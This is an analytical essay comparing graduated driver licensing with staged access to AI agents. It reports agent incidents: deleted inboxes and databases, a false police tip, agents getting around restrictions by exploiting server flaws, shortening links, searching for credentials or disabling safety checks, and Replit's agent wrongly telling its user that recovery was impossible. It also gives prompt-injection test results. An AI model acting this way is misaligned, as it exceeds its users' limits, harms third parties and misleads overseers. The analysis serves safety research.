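Walshe and colleagues describe a driver training experiment in DeKalb County, Georgia. A 2011 reanalysis found that trained drivers had 13.1% fewer crashes in the first six months, but the benefit had gone one to two years later. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a new trial in Pennsylvania that will randomly assign 999 learners to driving lessons, online hazard training or an unrelated course. All of them will go through the same licensing stages, so the trial will test the effect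 of training but not of staged licensing.

### A ban that outlasted its own end

The strongest evidence that a restriction can have lasting benefits comes from New South Wales. From July 2007, the state banned first-year drivers from carrying more than one passenger under 21 between 11 pm and 5 am. Such trips had accounted for 2.8% of their crashes but 18.3% of the deaths. Moore and Morris (2024), in *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*, linked every driver's licence record to police crash reports. To separate the ban's effect from that of other changes that month, they compared late-night crashes involving several passengers with similar daytime crashes, which the ban did not cover.

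The ban reduced the targeted crashes by 57%, according to Moore and Morris's 2021 working paper. It applied only in a driver's first year, but the number of these crashes stayed 44% lower in the second year and 24% lower in the third. By contrast, in three American studies that Moore and Morris cite, including Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway's, restrictions had no effect on crashes once they ended.

The lasting drop in collisions seems to come from habit rather than better driving skill. Moore and Morris looked at collisions in which the young driver was not at fault, the number of which should depend mainly on how much that person drives. These fell about as much as other collisions, both during the ban and afterwards. The drivers had apparently got used to not taking carloads of friends out late at night, and many did not start when the law allowed it. The lasting effect was weaker among people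 who were already driving when the ban began, which fits the idea that the ban shaped habits as they formed.

The results also show no sign that the ban slowed learning. If late-night trips with friends had taught drivers something essential, the groups that gave up most of these trips should have crashed more later. Instead, the types of crash that fell most in the first year also stayed lowest afterwards. The ban had little apparent effect on how many people got a licence, so it did not lead beginners to delay getting one.

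Agents have comparable combinations, such as the rights to read and to send in OWASP's example. A product could withhold one of these rights for the first few months while letting users practise almost everything else. If the New South Wales result carries over, some users would never turn on both. They would have fewer incidents without becoming better at supervising agents, and they would lose little if they had no real use for the combination.

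The ban mostly protected people other than the new drivers. First-year drivers accounted for only 4% of the reduction in deaths and hospital admissions, while their passengers accounted for 46% and other road users for 50%. An agent's mistakes can also harm people other than its user, such as a client whose details it sends to the wrong address. That is a reason to restrict beginners even when they are willing to accept the risk to themselves.

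### What carries over to agents

Teenagers with restricted licences crash less mainly because they drive less, and Masten argues that studies of only the youngest drivers exaggerate the benefit. A report on an agent with staged access would similarly exaggerate the benefit if it covered only each user's first month.

Restricted practice may also prepare people poorly for the next stage. A learner drives with an adult who can spot a hazard in time, and then has to manage alone. Crash risk peaks immediately after people get their licence, despite months of supervised driving. In New South Wales before the 2007 reform, the crash rate halved between the first and last three months of the first year of driving alone. Much of the learning seems to happen after supervision ends. Users of agents may likewise need extra safeguards in their first sessions at each new stage, such as a delay before the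 agent sends a message or a lower limit on deletions, and not only a longer earlier stage.

Avoiding the restrictions could be a bigger problem with agents than with cars. A teenager who wants to skip the rules has to go without driving alone for up to two years, and most who started late seem to have had other reasons for waiting. Someone who dislikes an agent's restrictions can switch to another agent the same day. However, a product can enforce its limits better than the police can enforce limits on teenagers' night driving.

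Age is the main reason to be careful with the comparison. TRL's *Graduated driver licensing in the Isle of Man* points out that a delay makes driving safer partly because people are older and more mature when they get full access. Teenagers mature between 16 and 18 even without driving practice, but an adult changes little while waiting two months for an agent's delete function. Age also makes the rise at 18 harder to interpret, because beginners at that age may drink more than those at 16, and agent users have no obvious equivalent.

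Cars also change more slowly than agents. A driver can rely for years on knowing how a car brakes in the rain, but what a user learns about an agent can become outdated when the agent switches to a new model.

The two tasks also differ in who makes the mistakes. Driver error accounts for an estimated 96% of crashes, according to research that Walshe and colleagues cite, so better drivers could in principle avoid most of them. But an agent can misread a clear request from a careful user, who may be unable to stop it if the action needs no approval. Even perfect learning by users would not prevent these incidents. If decades of licensing laws have produced little lasting improvement in driving, where nearly everything depends on the person, it would be optimistic to expect more from staged access to agents unless the early stages teach people better than supervised driving does.

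## Incident reports and staged product launches

Researchers can evaluate driver licensing laws because police record crashes and surveys record how much teenagers drive. Nobody keeps comparable public records for AI agents. The available evidence consists of accounts of single accidents and companies' reports on their staged product launches. Neither gives an incident rate, but the accounts often show how experienced the user was and what the agent could do. In one launch, Tesla required drivers to earn access to the software.

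### Accidents and the people in charge

Summer Yue started small with OpenClaw, as the guides advise, trying it on a test inbox for weeks before it emptied her real inbox in February 2026. In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue called the accident a "rookie mistake" and blamed overconfidence after the early success. Yue directs alignment research at Meta, so even an expert on AI safety can overtrust an agent after a successful trial.

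The trial had limited the size of the mailbox but apparently not what the agent could do to it. When the agent began deleting emails, Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer to shut it down. The software had lost her instruction to wait for permission. An instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Yue had earlier removed every one she could find in the agent's files, but did not know whether any remained.

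The first stage of the email ladder would probably have exposed the fault, because the agent would have worked on the full inbox and its attempts to delete emails would have failed. A longer trial on the small inbox would only have postponed the accident.

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software business community SaaStr, lost a database in July 2025 during a 12-day experiment with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the database, which held contact details for executives, during a code freeze, when the agent was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university blog.

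Lemkin did not start with limited access. According to SaaStr, Replit had no planning-only mode at the time, so the agent could destroy something during any interaction. A one-week beginner stage would have ended before the accident, and nine days of practice evidently did not prevent it. The accident might have happened later, or never, if the agent had not had access to live data.

Experience may have helped Lemkin afterwards. The agent told him that restoring the data would not work, but he recovered it by hand (Fortune, 2025). A beginner who believed the agent might have given up and lost the data permanently. People could well learn on low-risk tasks that an agent can be wrong about its own abilities.

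Some of the most experienced users of agents work for the companies that make them, and they have accidents too. Anthropic keeps an internal log of these accidents. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to the model taking initiative the user had not intended.

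Practice with an agent would help with only some of these. Anthropic also gives five examples adapted from the log, two of which began with a vague request. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it prepared to delete branches on the server as well. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name, though it could have been a colleague's. A user who had seen an agent misread vague requests many times might have named the branch or the job.

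In the other three examples, the user's wording hardly mattered. The agent searched for other credentials after a login failed, tried to put a script on an outside website to share it, and retried a failed release with the safety check switched off. Only a limit on what the agent could do, or someone checking the action, would have stopped these incidents. Anthropic chose the examples to explain a new safeguard, so they don't show how common each kind of incident is.

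### When the safe stage was not safe

One well-documented accident involved no ordinary user. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was not allowed to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but no rule barred it from submitting forms in general.

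The police website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did little damage. Testing is itself an early stage, in which a developer looks for an agent's faults before customers encounter them, but this test ran on the live web, where a fault could harm strangers. Blocking every submission to real websites would have prevented the tip regardless of how the instructions were worded.

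Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes three other kinds of action. Models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in a tool for fetching web pages. In one case that Bot Mutiny describes, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university's analysis tool. It found a script on the university's server that returned any requested file, used it to read the script's own code, and found a flaw there that let it run commands.

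Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. Practice on low-risk tasks might mislead users about this tendency. For example, an email assistant that can't open an attachment may find the same document in another folder, and the user will probably be pleased. With wider access, the same tendency could lead the assistant to use a password it found in an old message.

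Persistence also weakens any stage that relies on the agent to respect its limits. The six national agencies say in their guidance that an agent approved for low-risk work should not be able to move into riskier work by itself, and in the university case a model did roughly that.

A test can also be less isolated than the people running it believe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. A "read-only" stage has a similar fault if the agent's account also has write access, as in OWASP's database example.

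| Accident | Person in charge | Earlier limited stage | Likely effect of a better limited stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | AI safety researcher | Weeks on a small inbox | Exposing the fault before any loss |
| Lemkin's database | Software investor, nine days with the agent | None | Delay, unless the agent never reached live data |
| Branches deleted | Anthropic employee | Not reported | Perhaps a clearer request |
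| Token uploaded | Anthropic engineer | Not reported | Little, without a lasting limit on credentials |
| False police tip | Anthropic, in an automated test | The test itself | Prevention, if the test had blocked submissions |

### Instructions and enforced limits

Yue, Lemkin and Anthropic's testers all gave agents limits in words, which failed in different ways. The software lost Yue's instruction, Replit's agent broke Lemkin's freeze, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did something its list of bans didn't cover. Yan concludes from Yue's case that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a user may step in too late once the agent has started.

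Users could learn this lesson at a low-risk stage only if an instruction failed there. The agent followed Yue's instruction for weeks on the small inbox. A product could display the lesson in one sentence on the first day and enforce the limit for users who forget it.

Replit's repairs were of this kind. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would automatically separate the development database from the live app's database. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said this would prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit also promised easier recovery and a mode for planning with the agent without risking code. Its documentation now describes a separate live database that opens as read-only in Replit's database tool.

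The separation protects experienced users as much as new ones. The planning mode is closer to staged access because a cautious user can start there, but the announcement didn't require anyone to do so.

In response to the October findings, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its monitoring worked, and it built software that, in tests, blocked every case in the report. It is also modifying its training, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Turning off internet access amounts to moving the agent back a stage. If Anthropic restores access and incidents become rarer, the improvement will have come from the model and the software around it, since no user was learning to supervise the agent.

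### A browser agent's pilot

Companies often release a risky product to a small group first. In August 2025 Anthropic began a pilot of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its model read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. The pilot started with about 1,000 subscribers to Max, Anthropic's most expensive individual plan. Anthropic recommended that they begin with trusted sites and avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information. The extension asked for permission before risky actions such as purchases and blocked some categories of site.

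The main worry was prompt injection. Anthropic tested the agent on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without new safeguards, the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. With the safeguards, the rate fell to 11.2%. The safeguards also cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as instructions hidden in a page's code where a person would not see them.

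This gain came from the product rather than from user skill. Anthropic measured it with the agent working autonomously, so no user could catch an attack. The gain also came before the pilot could teach users anything, so a person who installed the extension on the first day got the full benefit.

By November 2025, Anthropic was reporting that an attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model with newer safeguards. Anthropic then opened the extension to all Max subscribers. The two rates come from different tests, so the difference between them is not an exact measure of improvement. The pilot may have helped lower the rate by showing Anthropic how people used the extension and what attacks they encountered, but better models and more internal testing could have produced the same drop.

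A lower attack success rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents once more people have access. Suppose 1,000 pilot users each meet one attack and 11.2% of the attacks succeed, for a total of 112. If 100,000 later users each meet one attack and 1% succeed, the total is 1,000. In this example, staged release cuts the risk per user by more than 90%, but the number of successful attacks is about nine times as high.

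### Tesla's safety score

Most agent developers widen access by date or by price, but Tesla once widened it based on how well users drove. Its Full Self-Driving Beta could steer, brake and turn on city streets, but the driver had to watch the road and take over when it made a mistake. The driver's job resembled supervising an AI agent. In September 2021, Tesla let owners who had bought the feature request the beta, and gave each applicant a safety score from 0 to 100 based on their driving. Those with a perfect score over a week got access first.

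The score depended on collision warnings, hard braking, sharp turns, following too closely and how often the car had switched off its Autopilot assistance because the driver ignored warnings. Tesla used these to predict how often a driver would crash, and converted the prediction into a score. The formula it published in 2021 was approximately

score = 115.38 − 22.53 × (predicted collisions per million miles)

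Tesla lowered the threshold in steps, to about 80 by the autumn of 2022. Its formula predicts 0.68 collisions per million miles for a driver with a score of 100 and 1.57 for a driver with a score of 80, so drivers at the new threshold were predicted to crash 2.3 times as often as the first group admitted.

Apart from the Autopilot measure, Tesla's score reflected how people drove by themselves. It did not test whether they noticed when the software was about to turn into the wrong lane. Careful drivers may well supervise the software carefully, but in the life-support experiments described earlier, people trained to catch one kind of failure were no better at catching another. A similar rule for AI agents would let people automate their email based on how well they write emails themselves.

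Tesla's finance chief said in October 2021 that customers using the score were 30% less likely to have a collision than others. Some may have driven more carefully because they wanted the beta, and those who signed up may have been more careful to begin with. The comparison also covered their driving in general, not their supervision of the beta. It doesn't show whether drivers stayed careful after they were admitted, when they had less reason to.

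The public record of crashes is too thin to show whether requiring a minimum driver score for access to Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta made the rollout safer. In November 2021, an owner told the US road safety regulator that the beta had steered a car into the wrong lane, where another vehicle hit it. In January 2022, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the programme had not had a single accident. Tesla does not appear to have published the beta's crash rates by driver score, which would be needed to judge the requirement.

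In October 2021 Tesla withdrew a new version of its driver-assistance software within about a day because it caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. The recall covered 11,704 cars. Most of the drivers had excellent driving scores, but good driving could not prevent the fault. Restricting access by driving score helped by keeping the faulty version off many other cars, but choosing the same number of drivers by lottery would have done that equally well.

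Tesla dropped the requirement in November 2022, when Musk announced that anyone in North America who had bought the feature could request it. He congratulated the engineers on a milestone, which suggests that Tesla credited better software for the change. Tesla also had a commercial reason to widen access. Many customers had paid thousands of dollars for a feature they could not use, and that quarter Tesla recorded $324 million in revenue that it had held back until the wider release. By the end of the year, about 400,000 customers in the US and Canada had access.

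In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because its Full Self-Driving beta could behave unsafely at junctions, for example by going straight from a turning lane. The recall does not show that Tesla was wrong to stop requiring drivers to earn access in November 2022, since the faults were in the software and the recall also covered cars whose drivers had earned access. Comparing crashes before and after that change would not settle the question either, because the software, the drivers and the roads they used all changed at the same time.

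### Waymo's move to freeways

Passengers in Waymo's driverless taxis do not supervise the car, so the company's launches show how staging works when it does not depend on users' skill. Waymo began driverless freeway trips for its own employees in Phoenix in January 2024. It opened freeway trips to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025, after years of paid driverless rides on city streets.

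The later stage still brought new failures. A November 2026 article in Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that several cars entered a freeway construction closure and that one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. The company says there were no injuries or collisions.

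Waymo's overall record was good at the time. By the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. But an average over so many miles can be a poor guide to how the cars handle a rare situation on one kind of road. Similarly, an email assistant could have a good record over a million drafts and still fail the first time it had to delete a shared folder.

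Separate stages also let Waymo suspend freeway trips without stopping its city service, which was providing more than half a million rides a week. If an agent had one setting for everything, its user would have to respond to a bad deletion by either revoking all its permissions or leaving in place the one that allowed the deletion. But limits on particular roads or actions mainly contain a failure after somebody has found it. Waymo had run driverless freeway trips for nearly three years, with only employees on board for the first 22 months, without eliminating the problem with construction closures.

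### What incident counts leave out

Experts feature prominently in these accidents. This shows that expertise does not guarantee safety, but not that experts have more accidents than beginners. Yue's post drew close to 10 million views, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), largely because a safety director had lost control of an agent. A shopkeeper who lost an inbox the same week would probably not have made the news. Experts also use agents more and give them harder jobs.

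Incident summaries often lack the facts needed to study staging. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, reports that the agent malfunctioned and ignored commands but omits the weeks of practice on a smaller inbox. A researcher sorting such summaries by cause would classify this case as a faulty agent and not learn that it followed a limited start.

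Some incidents surface late, or only because a company looks for them. Anthropic discovered the false police tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. A count of incidents at the end of August would have missed it and made July look better than it was. Agents that act anonymously or under a person's name will make this problem worse, because the recipient may never suspect that software was involved.

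Anthropic's count of security incidents depended on which records it searched. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and had a model examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

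There was one incident per 47,000 records in the first scan and one per 120 million in the last. Neither rate applies to ordinary users, because the first scan covered security tests of models without the usual safeguards, and the last included many records in which the model could not reach the internet. Comparing staged with immediate access requires the number of incidents per session at a given level of agent power, which none of the accident reports includes.

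Near misses are even harder to count. Anthropic tested its automatic reviewer on 52 real cases of dangerous overreach from its employees' sessions. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it excludes any that everyone overlooked. The reviewer let through about nine of the cases (17%). With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, and it could be higher still for overreach that nobody noticed.

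Outside such collections, a refused action usually leaves no public trace. If a user at the drafting stage corrects a wrong recipient, staging has worked as intended, but no incident database will record the correction. Accident reports therefore leave out most of the successes staged access might have, along with the many users who started with full access and had no trouble.
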